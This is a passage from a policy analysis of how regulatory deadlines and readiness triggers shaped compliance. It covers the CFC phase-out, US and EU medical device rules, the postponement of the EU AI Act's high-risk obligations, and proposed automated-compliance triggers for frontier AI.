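Fewer than half a dozen large companies made most of the world's CFCs, so regulators could watch a handful of factories. Several of those companies expected to sell the substitutes, and DuPont could afford to lose CFCs, which brought in only about 2% of its sales. Far more companies used CFCs, but the chemicals were such a small part of the price of a refrigerator or air conditioner that even a much more expensive substitute barely raised it.

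Governments could also measure compliance. Each country added its production and imports, subtracted its exports and weighted each chemical by how much ozone it destroys. Its limit was a percentage of its 1986 figure. A company could not satisfy such a rule with documents alone. The amount of safety work behind an AI model has no comparable measure, so AI developers could more easily meet an equally firm deadline that way.

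The treaty used trade rules to deal with companies and countries that might stay outside it. Within a year of its taking effect, the parties had to ban imports of CFCs from countries that had not joined, unless those countries could show they were complying anyway. Bans on products containing CFCs were to follow, and the parties had to consider banning products made with CFCs. Countries that stayed out would therefore lose customers. In a race, this kind of rule gives each company some assurance that its rivals cannot escape the cost of complying by moving.

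### Replacements that needed replacing

The dates pushed companies towards the substitutes closest to CFCs, some of which also harmed the environment. HCFCs still destroyed ozone, so the parties gave them a separate schedule. Industrialised countries had to cut consumption by 35% by 2004, 65% by 2010, 90% by 2015 and 99.5% by 2020, with the last permitted uses ending in 2030. HFCs, such as the refrigerant from DuPont's Texas factory, do not harm ozone but are strong greenhouse gases.

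A slower phase-out might have given companies time to find better chemicals, but it would also have put more CFCs in the air, and the early substitutes were much less harmful to ozone than CFCs. The parties partly addressed the problem by setting end dates for the transitional chemicals too, so a company investing in HCFCs after 1992 knew roughly how long it had to earn its money back.

The argument about readiness then began again over HFCs. According to C2ES (2015), an American climate think tank, participants at an April 2015 workshop questioned whether alternatives would be available in adequate quantities, from several suppliers and at reasonable prices. They also worried that a few companies' patents would keep others out, especially in developing countries. In October 2016, before every question was settled, the parties agreed on dated cuts in HFCs, with later dates for developing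 countries.

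## Medical devices: obligations waiting for regulators and certifiers

In the car and ozone cases, the timing of obligations depended mostly on industry developing something. For medical devices, it has depended more often on public authorities or the certifiers they appoint. Manufacturers could do little to speed up those bodies, and in the American case they had no reason to want to.

### Old devices on the lighter route

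Congress passed the Medical Device Amendments in 1976 after years of reports that devices had injured people. The best-known of these devices was the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive that had been implicated in at least 16 deaths by 1975, according to the Institute of Medicine's *Medical Devices and the Public's Health* (2011). The House committee behind the law also cited pacemaker failures.

The law sorts devices into three classes by risk. Class III, the highest, includes pacemakers and replacement heart valves. These normally need premarket approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which usually requires the manufacturer to submit clinical data and pass a factory inspection. Most devices in the middle class go through a simpler process, known as 510(k) after a section of the law. The manufacturer notifies the FDA 90 days before sale and shows that the device is "substantially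 equivalent" to one already on the market.

Congress made an exception for class III devices of types already on sale on 28 May 1976, when President Ford signed the law. Manufacturers of these devices, or of new devices equivalent to them, could use the lighter route until the FDA issued a regulation calling for approval applications for that type, as FDA (2012) explained when it finally issued one for implantable pacemakers. The duty to apply for approval therefore depended on the FDA acting, and for more than 170 types of device it had not yet done so. This was not quite a readiness trigger, because nobody had to declare that manufacturers could comply.

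The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, warned legislators in *Federal Regulation of Medical Devices* (1984) that the FDA had not yet reviewed any of the old class III devices and might not be able to for many years.

Congress responded in 1990 by giving the FDA until 1 December 1995 to order manufacturers to submit safety evidence on every remaining type, and then either move each type to a lower class or confirm it in class III. The agency had a further year to set a schedule for requiring approval of the types it kept in class III. But Congress set no date on which manufacturers would need approval if the FDA was late. The House committee also told the agency to take account of its limited resources, which gave it a ready excuse for delay.

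In its 1994 plan, the FDA said it would propose approval requirements for the 15 riskiest device types by 1996, gather evidence on another 58 by 1998, and deal with 44 little-used types in a single regulation. The plan therefore scheduled some work after Congress's deadline, and it gave no completion dates.

GAO's *Medical Devices* (2009) reports that between fiscal years 2003 and 2007 the FDA cleared 228 submissions for class III devices, covering 24 types, by the lighter route and granted 170 original approvals by the full route. The devices cleared by the lighter route were more likely than those in the lower classes to be implants, to sustain life or to pose a significant risk. FDA officials agreed that the agency should finish its work on these devices but would not say when.

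Even on the lighter route, the FDA cleared only 67% of these class III submissions, compared with 90% of submissions for the lower classes. GAO counted clearances, not injuries, so we can't tell from its figures how many patients the delay harmed.

Cost probably explains much of the delay. GAO reported that in 2005 a full approval review cost the FDA about $870,000, while a review by the lighter route cost about $18,200. Each regulation the agency issued would therefore add expensive reviews to its workload, and the Institute of Medicine noted that the funding Congress gave the FDA often bore little relation to the duties it assigned. In 2009 manufacturers paid a standard fee of $200,725 for a full application and $3,693 for the lighter route, not including the cost of any clinical trial.

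### How the backlog ended

In April 2009, three months after the GAO report, the FDA asked manufacturers and the public for safety evidence on all the device types still awaiting a decision. There were 26, compared with GAO's 24, because GAO had counted only types with recent clearances. For each type, the agency had to review the science, consult an expert panel, publish a proposal, consider comments and issue a final decision. In 2012 Congress let it use administrative orders instead of full rulemaking, according to FDA's *515 Program Initiative*.

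The agency settled the first four types in 2011 and the last, a device that passes small electric currents through the skull, in December 2019. The last decision came 43 years after the original law and 24 years after Congress's deadline. Two kinds of metal-on-metal hip joint stayed on the lighter route until 2016.

The FDA's *515 Project Status* lists the outcome for each type. Ten of the 26 stayed in class III and now needed full approval, ten moved to a lower class, and the FDA split the other six according to their use or technology. These outcomes partly justify waiting, because if Congress had required approval for all 26 types on a fixed date, manufacturers of the ten lower-risk types would have paid for applications that the FDA later decided were unnecessary.

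But a fixed date would also have given manufacturers more incentive to help classify devices. They could petition the FDA to move a device to a lower class, but under the 1976 law a company with a low-risk device had little reason to do so, since it already had the lighter route. If approval had been due to become compulsory by, say, 1986, that company would have had a strong reason to submit its safety data early, and the agency could have spent its time on the dangerous devices. Congress had shifted the burden in much this way in 1970, when it made carmakers prove that they needed more time.

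### A database that had to be finished first

In 2017 the EU replaced its older device laws with two regulations, the Medical Device Regulation and a companion regulation for diagnostics such as blood tests. Both provide for a shared database, EUDAMED, meant to record each device's manufacturer, certificates and reported problems. Because companies could not enter data until the database worked, legislators tied the duties to use it to a readiness trigger. The Commission had to verify, on the basis of an independent audit, that EUDAMED worked and then publish a notice. The duties would begin six months after that notice.

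Under the original trigger, nobody had to use any part of EUDAMED until the whole database worked. The database consists of seven electronic systems, which the Commission built as six modules. The legislators probably set the trigger this way because the modules share records. For example, a report of a faulty device has to refer to a registered device, which belongs to a registered company.

Compulsory use of the systems therefore had to wait for the slowest one. Companies could register themselves voluntarily from December 2020 and their devices from October 2021, according to the European Commission. By 2024 the Commission had finished four of the seven systems and expected to finish two more that year. The last, for clinical studies, was badly delayed because its requirements and workflows were complex. The preamble to the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1860*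 (2024) acknowledges that this system was holding back compulsory use of the others.

Under the 2024 regulation, the duties attached to each system now start six months after the Commission gives notice that the system is functional. Manufacturers have 12 months from that notice to enter devices they already sell, and notified bodies, the organisations that certify devices, have 18 months to enter existing certificates.

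After an audit in June 2025, the Commission published its first notice on 27 November. It covered four modules, which became compulsory on 28 May 2026, as BASG's *Mandatory use of the first four modules of EUDAMED* (2025), an announcement by the Austrian regulator, set out:

- registration of companies;
- registration of devices;
- notified bodies and certificates;
- market surveillance, which only public authorities use.

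Two modules, one for vigilance (reports of serious incidents and the follow-up to them) and one for clinical studies, still had no start date when these four became compulsory. Osborne Clarke's law firm note *EU triggers mandatory Eudamed use for diagnostics and medtech from May 2026* (2025) lists both as still to follow. The wait will be especially long for clinical studies. The EU will require all national authorities to assess multi-country studies jointly, but only from five years after the module's notice. If the notice came at the end of 2026, the requirement would start at the end of 2031.

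The delay probably did only modest harm, because the older national reporting rules continue until each EUDAMED module takes over. Manufacturers still had to report incidents, but regulators and patients had no single place to look them up. Manufacturers also could not delay the trigger by hiding their progress, as carmakers could in California, because the Commission was building the database.

The design still had a flaw that a backstop date would have exposed sooner. As the date approached, legislators would have had to choose between postponing everything and splitting the database into parts. EUDAMED's trigger has no such date, unlike the one the Commission later proposed for the AI Act, which also ran for a set number of months after a notice. Without a backstop, use of the finished device module stayed voluntary for more than four and a half years.

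### Too few certifiers

The main duties in the Medical Device Regulation had fixed dates. They were due to apply from 26 May 2020, but legislators delayed them by a year because of the pandemic. Devices certified under the old laws could stay on sale during a transition that ended on 26 May 2024. To stay on sale after that, they needed a new certificate from a notified body, under stricter rules on clinical evidence.

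The certifiers also had to qualify again. A notified body could issue certificates under the new regulation only after the authorities had examined and designated it, and by late 2021 that process was taking 842 days on average. In January 2023 there were 36 designated bodies, and 26 more applications were pending.

According to the European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), manufacturers had filed 8,120 applications and notified bodies had issued 1,990 certificates by October 2022. But 21,376 old certificates were due to expire between January 2023 and 26 May 2024, about 17,100 of them in the last five months. At the then-current pace, notified bodies would have issued around 7,000 new certificates by May 2024. The notified bodies thought they might finish replacing the old ones by December 2027.

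The Commission blamed both sides, saying notified bodies lacked capacity and many manufacturers had not prepared. The fault is hard to apportion because a manufacturer facing a queue of two years or more had less reason to hurry its paperwork, and a notified body with few complete files had less reason to hire. The deadline also applied only to manufacturers. Nobody faced a penalty if the authorities designated certifiers slowly, although manufacturers' ability to comply depended on it.

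By early 2023 the threat to enforce the deadline was no longer credible, because enforcing it would have deprived hospitals of thousands of devices that doctors considered safe. The Commission proposed an extension on 6 January, without an impact assessment because the matter was urgent, and Parliament and the Council had agreed on a text by 22 February.

### An extension that had to be earned

To qualify for the extension, a manufacturer had to meet the milestones below, as described by DQS, a certification company, and ANMDMR (2023), the Romanian regulator.

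| Date | What the manufacturer needed |
|---|---|
| 26 May 2024 | A quality management system that meets the new regulation, and a formal application for certification |
| 26 September 2024 | A signed agreement with a notified body |
| 31 December 2027 | A certificate for each class III device and most class IIb implants |
| 31 December 2028 | A certificate for each of the other devices covered |

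The original deadline therefore remained as a filing deadline. A company that had done nothing by 26 May 2024 lost the right to sell its old devices, so an unprepared company could no longer count on getting more time because the rest of the industry was unprepared too. The extension is a practical attempt at a suspension clause that helps only companies that make a real effort. It also avoids much of the unfairness that the American court feared in 1973, because idle companies did not get the same relief as rivals that had prepared early.

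Manufacturers responded to the milestones. The Austrian National Public Health Institute's *Study supporting the monitoring of the availability of medical devices* (2026), a series of surveys of notified bodies for the Commission, counted 5,563 new applications between the end of February and the end of June 2024, more than twice the number in the four months before or the four months after. Companies and notified bodies signed 2,366 agreements in the four months that included the September milestone and 747 in the next four.

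The applications companies filed were often incomplete. In February 2026 only 14 of the 52 notified bodies reported that most submissions arrived with the required documents, down from 19 of 50 the previous June. Team-NB, the notified bodies' trade association, says that 65% of files lack at least half the information needed. An application works as a milestone because a regulator can easily verify that it was filed, but it is weak evidence of safety work because a company can file one with little effort. Legislators could have set a later milestone for a complete technical file but did not.

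Another condition may have discouraged improvements. A device kept its extension only if the manufacturer made no significant change to its design or purpose. A company that found a better material for an implant in 2025 would have had to get the new version certified before selling it, but could keep selling the old version until the end of 2027.

### Why certifiers ran short of work

By 2026 certifiers, once in short supply, had too little work. Eglovitch (2026) reported in *Team NB survey shows slowdown in growth of MDR and IVDR certificates* that Team-NB's members had cut their device assessors by 8% in 2025 and their subcontractors by 21%. The association said that submissions were still down and that some notified bodies might have to close. New assessors need 12 to 18 months of training, so notified bodies cannot quickly replace the staff they have lost.

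The drop in that report's headline growth rate makes the slowdown in certification look worse than it is. The number of certificates doubled in 2023 and again in 2024 but rose by only 45% in 2025, from 11,292 to 16,453. These appear to be running totals, so the growth rate would fall even if members issued the same number each year. Members issued about 5,200 certificates in 2025, down slightly from about 5,600 in 2024.

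The Austrian institute's figures suggest that the real change was in applications. The table shows how much the institute's running totals rose in each twelve-month period.

| Twelve months to the end of October | New device applications | New device certificates | New diagnostics applications |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 9,726 | 3,609 | 657 |
| 2024 | 10,191 | 4,898 | 721 |
| 2025 | 5,070 | 7,010 | 1,104 |

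Device applications fell by half in the last year, or by about two-thirds on another count in the same survey. The number of certificates kept rising because notified bodies were still working through the surge of applications from 2024. Most bodies take 13 to 18 months after signing an agreement to certify a company's quality system, and often longer when they must also assess a product. At that pace, they would have finished the 2024 applications around the end of 2025. Notified bodies added only 503 certificates between November 2025 and February 2026, compared with 2,676 in the previous four months, though part of the drop came from bodies changing how they count.

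The extension may have caused the job losses by removing the pressure to comply. A study by the consultancy EY for the Commission instead attributed them to the complexity of the rules, and found that more than half of EU device companies had cut their product ranges. Complexity surely deters some companies, but the rules were just as complex in 2023, when applications were climbing.

Diagnostics offer a better test because their regulation has similar requirements but a later transition timetable. Some of the same notified bodies also enforce it. If complexity had driven the fall in device applications, applications for diagnostics should have fallen too, but they rose by about half. This suggests that the timetable mattered more than the complexity of the rules, although the numbers are small and many diagnostics need a notified body for the first time.

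So the extension probably did cause most of the swing, but partly because its filing milestones were strict. They pulled several years of applications into the first nine months of 2024, which made a later drop almost inevitable. The distant final dates had a more worrying effect. After September 2024, a manufacturer with a signed agreement faced no further deadline for three or four years, and many seem to have been slow to send in their documents. Notified bodies cannot begin a review until the technical file is complete, so they could be short of work while thousands of applications remained open.

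Meanwhile, the number of certifiers designated for devices rose from 36 in January 2023 to 52 in February 2026, and lack of resources accounted for only about 6% of the reasons they gave for refusing applications. Like the suppliers who built exhaust devices for California in the early 1960s, they had invested because of a rule that did not bring them the customers they expected. The certifiers' association has an interest in making this claim, since manufacturers pay its members for certificates, but the application figures support it.

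Of the roughly 18,000 device certificates issued by the end of February 2026, only about 9,700 were first-time certificates, less than half the number of old certificates that were due to expire by May 2024. The two counts do not correspond exactly, and companies have dropped some products, but thousands of devices probably still need certificates by the end of 2027 or 2028. A review that takes 13 to 18 months must start between July and November 2026 to finish on 31 December 2027. Manufacturers of high-risk implants that have put off submitting their files may face a queue again, with fewer assessors to handle it.

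Legislators set one filing date for every class of device and only two final dates, a year apart. If they had instead spread the final dates out, with a fifth of devices due each year from 2024, notified bodies would have had steadier work and a reason to keep their staff.

### Waiting for the next revision

On 16 December 2025 the Commission gave manufacturers another reason to hold back by proposing a wider revision of both regulations. The evaluation behind the proposal found unnecessary costs, administrative bottlenecks and delays in getting devices to patients, according to *Medical devices*, a summary for the European Parliament (Amand-Eeckhout, 2026).

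According to the law firm Crowell & Moring, the proposal would move some devices into lower risk classes, including reusable surgical instruments and, most notably, software, so notified bodies would have less to check in some cases. Trevino notes in *Everyone Is Only Reading The MDR Half Of Europe's Reform* that it would also end the requirement to renew certificates every five years.

A software company that doesn't need its certificate until the end of 2028 now has good reason to wait. Suppose certification costs 30 and the company thinks there is an even chance that the revision will make it unnecessary. Waiting for legislators to decide saves 15 on average, as long as the company still has time to get certified if they keep the requirement. Team-NB expects submissions to keep falling until the vote.

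The proposal appeared more than a year after device applications began to fall, so it cannot have started the decline. But the Commission launched its evaluation in 2024, and companies had already seen legislators postpone the device and diagnostics rules twice each. On Kleit's reasoning, that alone would lead them to put off preparing. The milestones countered this in 2024 by making relief conditional, but they cannot do so for a revision that would remove some requirements altogether.

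Parliament and the Council have to agree on the final text. Parliament's public health committee has approved a version that largely keeps the proposal, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*, and the member states have taken their own position. The association of Germany's TÜV testing companies, some of which certify devices, welcomed parts of that position in TÜV-Verband's *Medizinprodukte* but warned that fewer independent checks would create safety gaps. Certifiers lose business when checks are removed, so they have a financial interest in keeping them. Companies that have already paid for a certificate may also object if competitors that waited no longer need one.

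## The EU AI Act: a readiness trigger proposed and rejected

The AI Act uses the same product-safety system as the medical device rules, so its drafters also set fixed dates that firms could comfortably meet only if other bodies finished their work first. Device makers had too few certifiers, while AI providers were mainly short of technical standards. When the standards were not ready in time, the Commission proposed delaying the duties until they were.

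### Which AI the timetable covers

The high-risk rules apply to two groups of systems. Stand-alone systems are high-risk because of what people use them for, such as police work, screening job applicants or controlling access to essential services. Embedded systems are high-risk because they perform a safety function in a product that EU safety law already covers, such as a lift or a medical device. The original start dates were 2 August 2026 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2027 for embedded ones.

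Both groups are uses of AI, whereas the main duties on frontier developers concern their models. Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Under EU Law*, explain how the two sets of rules divide responsibility. If a company builds a recruitment agent on another firm's language model, the company must meet the high-risk rules for the agent, and the model's developer must meet the rules for the model in the chapter on general-purpose models, which already applies. A frontier developer falls under the high-risk timetable mainly when it sells its own system for one of the listed uses. The dispute over that timetable still matters for frontier AI because it shows how lawmakers reacted when the Commission proposed a readiness trigger.

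### Standards that did not arrive

The Act requires high-risk systems to be accurate, robust, secure and open to human oversight, but it doesn't specify what error rate or test would be good enough. Two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, are supposed to fill that gap through a joint committee on AI. The committee drafts a standard and puts it out for public enquiry, and the bodies then publish it.

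Nannini and colleagues list seven main draft standards as of January 2026. They cover quality management (the procedures by which a provider runs its own development and checks), risk management, datasets, bias, cybersecurity, accuracy and robustness, and a group of topics that includes logging and human oversight. Only the quality management draft had been through public enquiry, and the other six were still working drafts about seven months before the duties were due to bind. CEN and CENELEC had already agreed to publish the six most delayed drafts straight after a successful enquiry vote, and aimed to finish by the end of 2026.

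By 21 October 2026 only the quality management standard had come out, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service. Even if the committee meets its latest target, the full set of standards will arrive about twenty months after the Commission's original deadline.

Firms did not strictly need the standards, because the requirements have been in the Act since 2024 and a provider may show in its own way that it meets them. Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald (2026), in *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems*, tried to prepare a system without the standards. They rebuilt the emotion-recognition software from an art installation in which a film changes with the viewer's expression, a use that the Act classes as high-risk. They assessed it with a catalogue of questions from Fraunhofer, a German research organisation. The first version lacked the data on race and age needed to test whether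 it worked equally well for everyone. They changed the training and test data and fixed other faults that testing had exposed. The resulting system was more accurate and treated demographic groups more evenly.

The exercise covered only two of the catalogue's six areas, and the researchers concluded that it could not prove compliance. The system was also small, and no commercial launch depended on it. But the exercise suggests that a provider can do much useful safety work before any standard exists, and that the main thing it lacks is legal certainty that the work will be enough.

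Standards may not completely settle that question either. *MARLA* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues, 2026) reports that experts have not agreed what level of bias, robustness, accuracy or explainability counts as compliance in a given setting, and that much of the assessment will therefore rest on expert judgement. This makes a readiness trigger harder to apply, because an official deciding whether the tools for complying with the AI Act are "adequate" has no numerical threshold like the 275 parts per million that California's board could test a device against in the 1960s.

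### How the trigger would have worked

On 19 November 2025, the European Commission proposed that the duties for stand-alone systems start six months after a declaration of readiness, and those for embedded systems twelve months after it. Without a declaration, the duties would have started on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for embedded ones.

The text gave the Commission wide discretion. The Commission's own guidelines could count as support for compliance, and it was preparing a dozen sets of them, so it could have declared readiness while the standards committee was still drafting. It also had no deadline for making the decision.

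The backstop dates limited the decision's effect. A decision after 2 June 2027, six months before the 2 December 2027 backstop, would have changed nothing for stand-alone systems. For embedded systems, the same would have applied to a decision after 2 August 2027.

| Commission declares readiness on | Stand-alone systems must comply from | Embedded systems must comply from |
|---|---|---|
| 1 October 2026 | 1 April 2027 | 1 October 2027 |
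| 1 January 2027 | 1 July 2027 | 1 January 2028 |
| 2 June 2027 | 2 December 2027 | 2 June 2028 |
| 2 August 2027 | 2 December 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Never | 2 December 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The trigger could have brought the duties forward from their backstop dates by at most about ten months for stand-alone systems and a year for embedded systems. That would have required it to become law on 27 July 2026, when the actual amendment did, and the Commission to declare readiness the same day. Stand-alone systems would then have had to comply from 27 January 2027 and embedded systems from 27 July 2027. Only one standard had been published by late October, so a decision early enough to bring the duties forward by more than a few months looks unlikely, unless the Commission had been willing to rely on its own guidelines.

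This trigger was much less open-ended than California's, which could have stayed unmet indefinitely. Slow work on standards could have given firms at most about ten extra months for stand-alone systems and about twelve for embedded ones. Companies whose engineers sit on the standards committee would still have had a small reason not to hurry, because finishing early could bring the duties forward for everyone. A fixed date gives these companies a reason to hurry if they expect it to hold, because the duties will bind whether or not there is a standard to follow.

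The short notice was a bigger practical problem. A provider that needed twelve months to prepare could not wait for a decision that gave it six. It would have had to guess when the Commission would act and start work at least half a year before that. The law firm William Fry told clients in its guide *EU Digital Omnibus Proposal* (2025) that nobody knew when the decision would come or whether the proposal would pass, and advised them to keep preparing. Such uncertainty can be useful. In Cadot and Sinclair-Desgagné's model, the risk of a surprise rule keeps a firm working. But less cautious firms might have planned for the backstop as if it were the real date.

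### Why lawmakers wanted dates

Parliament and the Council accepted the Commission's case for delay and rejected only its readiness trigger. According to PPC Land's *EU Parliament committee backs AI Act delay with fixed 2027 deadline*, the two members who led the file in Parliament, Arba Kokalari and Michael McNamara, called a postponement "necessary" because standards, guidelines and national authorities were late. They wrote the dates into the law instead of leaving them to a later decision. Their committees agreed on 18 March 2026 by 101 votes to 9, and the European Parliament's *MEPs support postponement of certain rules on artificial intelligence* cites predictability and legal certainty as the reason. The full Parliament also agreed, by 569 votes to 45, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Artificial Intelligence Act*.

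The Council had reached the same view on 13 March. Its presidency promised "greater legal certainty" in a statement reprinted in EACCNY's *Council Agrees Position to Streamline Rules on Artificial Intelligence*. Both institutions opposed the trigger, so the deal they struck on 7 May did not include it.

Legal certainty, the lawmakers' reason for fixing the dates, helps firms that are hiring staff and booking auditors, but it has little to do with safety. The lawmakers took the latest dates that the Commission's text allowed and made them the only dates. The duties can no longer start in the middle of 2027, as they might have under the proposal. The fixed deadline was therefore slightly more lenient than the proposed trigger, although fixed deadlines usually sound stricter.

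Nobody seems to have studied how firms would respond to each design. The Commission did not carry out an impact assessment, saying there were "no policy options that could meaningfully be tested and compared". Niestadt, who briefed Parliament on the proposal, points out that the EU's own guidelines call for an assessment whenever the Commission has a choice between alternatives. There was at least one alternative, which Parliament and the Council adopted.

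### Who wanted what

In Niestadt's account of the lobbying, businesses disagreed about the trigger. CCIA Europe, a trade association of technology companies, asked for the two fixed dates that became law. The sporting goods federation FESI also welcomed what the European Outdoor Group calls the removal of conditionality, but would have preferred one date for both groups of systems.

SME United, which speaks for small businesses, wanted the duties tied to the standards and to official guidance. Small firms have the strongest case for this because they need someone to tell them what "robust" means, while large companies can pay lawyers and engineers to work it out. The Commission first estimated that compliance would cost a company at most €10,000 and has since conceded that several of its cost estimates may have been too low. But under the proposal's backstop, the duties would have applied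 to small firms in December 2027 even if no standard had appeared, so the trigger did not guarantee them what they asked for. When the Commission consulted small firms, they mostly requested tools and guidance rather than changes to the law.

The telecoms associations Connect Europe and GSMA asked for the most, wanting the high-risk rules to wait until one year after the harmonised standards were in place. Without a firm backstop, that would be a trigger like California's, and it would depend on committees on which industry is well represented.

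Consumer and civil rights groups mostly opposed both designs because they opposed the delay. Before the proposal came out, civil society organisations and trade unions called on the Commission to stop any attempt to reopen the Act. The consumer organisation BEUC objected to the postponement afterwards. The EU's Economic and Social Committee, an advisory body of employers, workers and other groups, however, supported aligning the dates with the standards.

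Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, criticizes the result on different grounds. She thinks the Act asks too much of high-risk systems, and that the amendment only gave Brussels more time without fixing that problem. If she is right, the old complaints will return with the new dates. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) makes the related point for clients that businesses have longer to prepare but not materially less work to do.

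### The dates in force

Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 sets a start date of 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, sixteen months later than planned, and 2 August 2028 for embedded ones, a year later than planned. The Council gave its final approval on 29 June 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Timeline*, and the law took effect on 27 July.

Between the proposal in November and that day, a provider of hiring software had three possible start dates to plan for. If the amendment failed, it had to comply on 2 August 2026. If the Commission's text passed, it might have to comply at any time from early 2027. If the date Parliament and the Council wanted was adopted, it had until December 2027. Firms were therefore least certain of their deadline in the months when they should have been finishing their preparations.

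The European Union also narrowed the rules themselves. An AI component that only assists users, saves time or improves performance no longer counts as a safety component unless its failure would endanger people or property. The EU moved machinery out of the main regime, and the Commission will write AI requirements into the separate machinery law instead. By 2 August 2027 the Commission must decide which of the Act's requirements it can limit for other products whose own safety laws already give equal protection. A lift manufacturer therefore has a reason to wait until then to prepare, like the software companies waiting for the revision of the device rules.

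### Selling the first unit early

The amendment keeps the exemption for systems already on the market. If one unit was sold before the start date, the whole type and model is exempt until its design changes significantly. Employers and others who use the system are exempt on the same terms. Only systems meant for public authorities must eventually comply even if their design does not change.

The postponement can therefore exempt some private-sector systems permanently, as well as delay obligations for others. A CV-sorting tool that first went on sale in October 2026 would have had to comply at once under the old date, but may never have to under the new one. The same applies to other hiring, credit-scoring and similar tools that first go on sale during the sixteen added months.

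Firms can also plan for it. Suppose a provider intends to launch a tool in February 2028 and expects compliance to cost 30, as in the earlier worked example. If it sells one unit in November 2027 instead, it can put off that cost until the next significant redesign. Rushing the launch is worthwhile if the resulting bugs, lost reputation and overtime cost less than the delay is worth. At an interest rate of 10% a year, the delay is worth about 18 for a product that the provider expects to leave largely unchanged for ten years.

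The exemption then discourages improvement. If a redesign would earn the provider an extra 20 but require it to spend 30 on compliance, the provider will leave the tool as it is, even if the redesign would make it fairer or more reliable. The medical device extension had the same flaw. Buyers may counter this by requiring compliant products in their contracts, and large employers worried about discrimination claims probably will.

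It is harder to judge what counts as a significant change for AI than for a pacemaker. A hiring tool built on someone else's language model may behave differently when the model's developer replaces it, even though the tool's provider has redesigned nothing. Nannini and colleagues discuss a similar difficulty in telling expected adaptation from substantial modification in agents that adapt as they run. A strict reading of "significant change" would end most software exemptions within months, while a loose one could keep old systems outside the rules for years.

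The same amendment contains a better model for systems already on the market. Providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video must mark the output as artificial from 2 August 2026, but those whose systems were on the market before that day have until 2 December 2026 to comply. Parliament proposed a grace period of three months and the Commission and Council proposed six, but all three assumed that it should end. A similar deadline for older high-risk systems would have limited the advantage of selling early to a fixed number of months.

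### Whether waiting paid

A provider that had prepared for 2 August 2026 lost money by doing so. Suppose it spent 30 to be ready on time. At the same interest rate, spending that money sixteen months early costs 4. If the final standards force it to redo a quarter of the work, it loses another 7.5. A rival that waited would have avoided both losses and saved 11.5, provided that the date moved.

Whether it made sense to wait depended on how likely a delay looked and how much lateness would have cost without one. If a firm put the chance of postponement at one half, waiting made sense as long as lateness would have cost less than 11.5. Once Parliament's committees had voted 101 to 9 for a delay, a firm might have put the chance at 0.95. Waiting then made sense unless lateness would have cost more than about 218, almost the full loss of 230 that the worked example assigns to a firm with nothing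 ready. With many national authorities not yet in place, lateness would probably have cost much less. A rival that used the extra time to get an exempt system on sale did better still, because it may not have to spend the 30 for years.

The careful firm did benefit from its spending. If its experience resembled that of Autischer and colleagues, its product improved, and it has less to do before December 2027. But competitors got sixteen months to sell systems without doing that work, and the amendment did not compensate the careful firm for their advantage.

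Legislators could have attached conditions to the delay. The 2023 extension for medical devices went only to manufacturers that had a quality management system and had applied for certification by a set date, and applications surged before that date. The AI amendment gave firms the same delay regardless of how much they had prepared. It also postponed almost all the high-risk duties for each group together, although the standard for quality management was well ahead of the others. The duty to run a quality management system could have started first, just as the EU eventually split EUDAMED into parts so that the finished ones could take effect before the rest.

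Unconditional relief has a fair defence, although a simple condition was still possible, such as completing a risk assessment by August 2026 and keeping it on file for inspection. Public bodies and committees were to blame for the late standards and missing authorities, and a provider could not file papers with a national authority that did not exist. Applying to an outside certifier would not have worked as a condition for most stand-alone systems either, because only biometric systems may need one.

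### Whether the new dates will hold

The first postponement is firms' best evidence about whether there will be a second, and it suggests that the new dates may not hold. When the support for compliance was late, lawmakers voted by a large majority for a postponement, six days before the original deadline. Most of the standards are still unpublished. The proposed trigger would not have reduced the risk of another delay, because its backstop dates were the same and Parliament and the Council could have postponed them too.

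Lawmakers did try to remove the cause by telling the Commission, in the preamble, to have standards, guidance and other support in place in time. They also set it some deadlines. Guidelines on combining the Act with product safety laws are due by 1 August 2027, and guidance on monitoring systems after sale by 2 September 2027, three months before the first duties bind. The Commission faces no penalty for missing these deadlines, and American agencies' record with statutory deadlines suggests that it may well be late. Even if the monitoring guidance arrives on time, providers will have little time to act on it.

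The last amendment took 250 days from proposal to entry into force, even though, as White & Case notes, lawmakers split it from a wider package to speed it up. At that pace, a proposal to move the 2 December 2027 date would have to appear by late March 2027. It could come later, since the 2023 device extension took about two months from proposal to adoption. By spring 2027, firms should know whether the six late standards have come out. If they have, the main official argument for another delay will no longer apply. A provider that needs a full year to prepare cannot wait for that evidence, because it must start by 2 December 2026.

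## Triggers proposed for frontier AI: automated compliance and capability thresholds

Two months after the European Commission proposed its readiness trigger for high-risk AI, the American legal scholars O'Keefe and Frazier (2026) proposed an "automatability trigger" in *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI*. Under it, some AI safety duties would start only once AI can do most of the compliance work cheaply. By then, frontier developers had spent more than two years under their own risk triggers, promising stronger safeguards whenever a model reached a set level of ability. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, abandoned the strictest part of its promise in February 2026.

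### A bargain over timing

Cullen O'Keefe, research director at the Institute for Law & AI, tends to favour regulation, while Kevin Frazier, of the University of Texas law school, tends to prefer waiting. Both expect AI systems to become good at the work that AI laws require, such as testing models, compiling transparency reports and telling regulators about incidents. Some requirements can't be automated, such as testing by humans or a six-month wait before a developer releases a model's weights.

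In *AI Will Automate Compliance. How Can AI Policy Capitalize?* (2026), O'Keefe and Frazier describe the automated-compliance trigger as a trade in which supporters of regulation agree to wait and opponents commit now to rules that will bind later. A fixed deadline could achieve the same trade, but they think the right date is too hard to pick while nobody knows how fast AI will progress.

Proponents expect the trigger to help small firms most. Many proposals spare small firms by covering only models trained with a great deal of computing power. That limits which firms pay for compliance but not how much they pay, whereas the trigger would cap the cost for every firm. Once the law was enacted, toolmakers could also expect future customers. Legislators would run less risk of regulating too early, because the rules would cost firms nothing until a cheap compliance tool existed.

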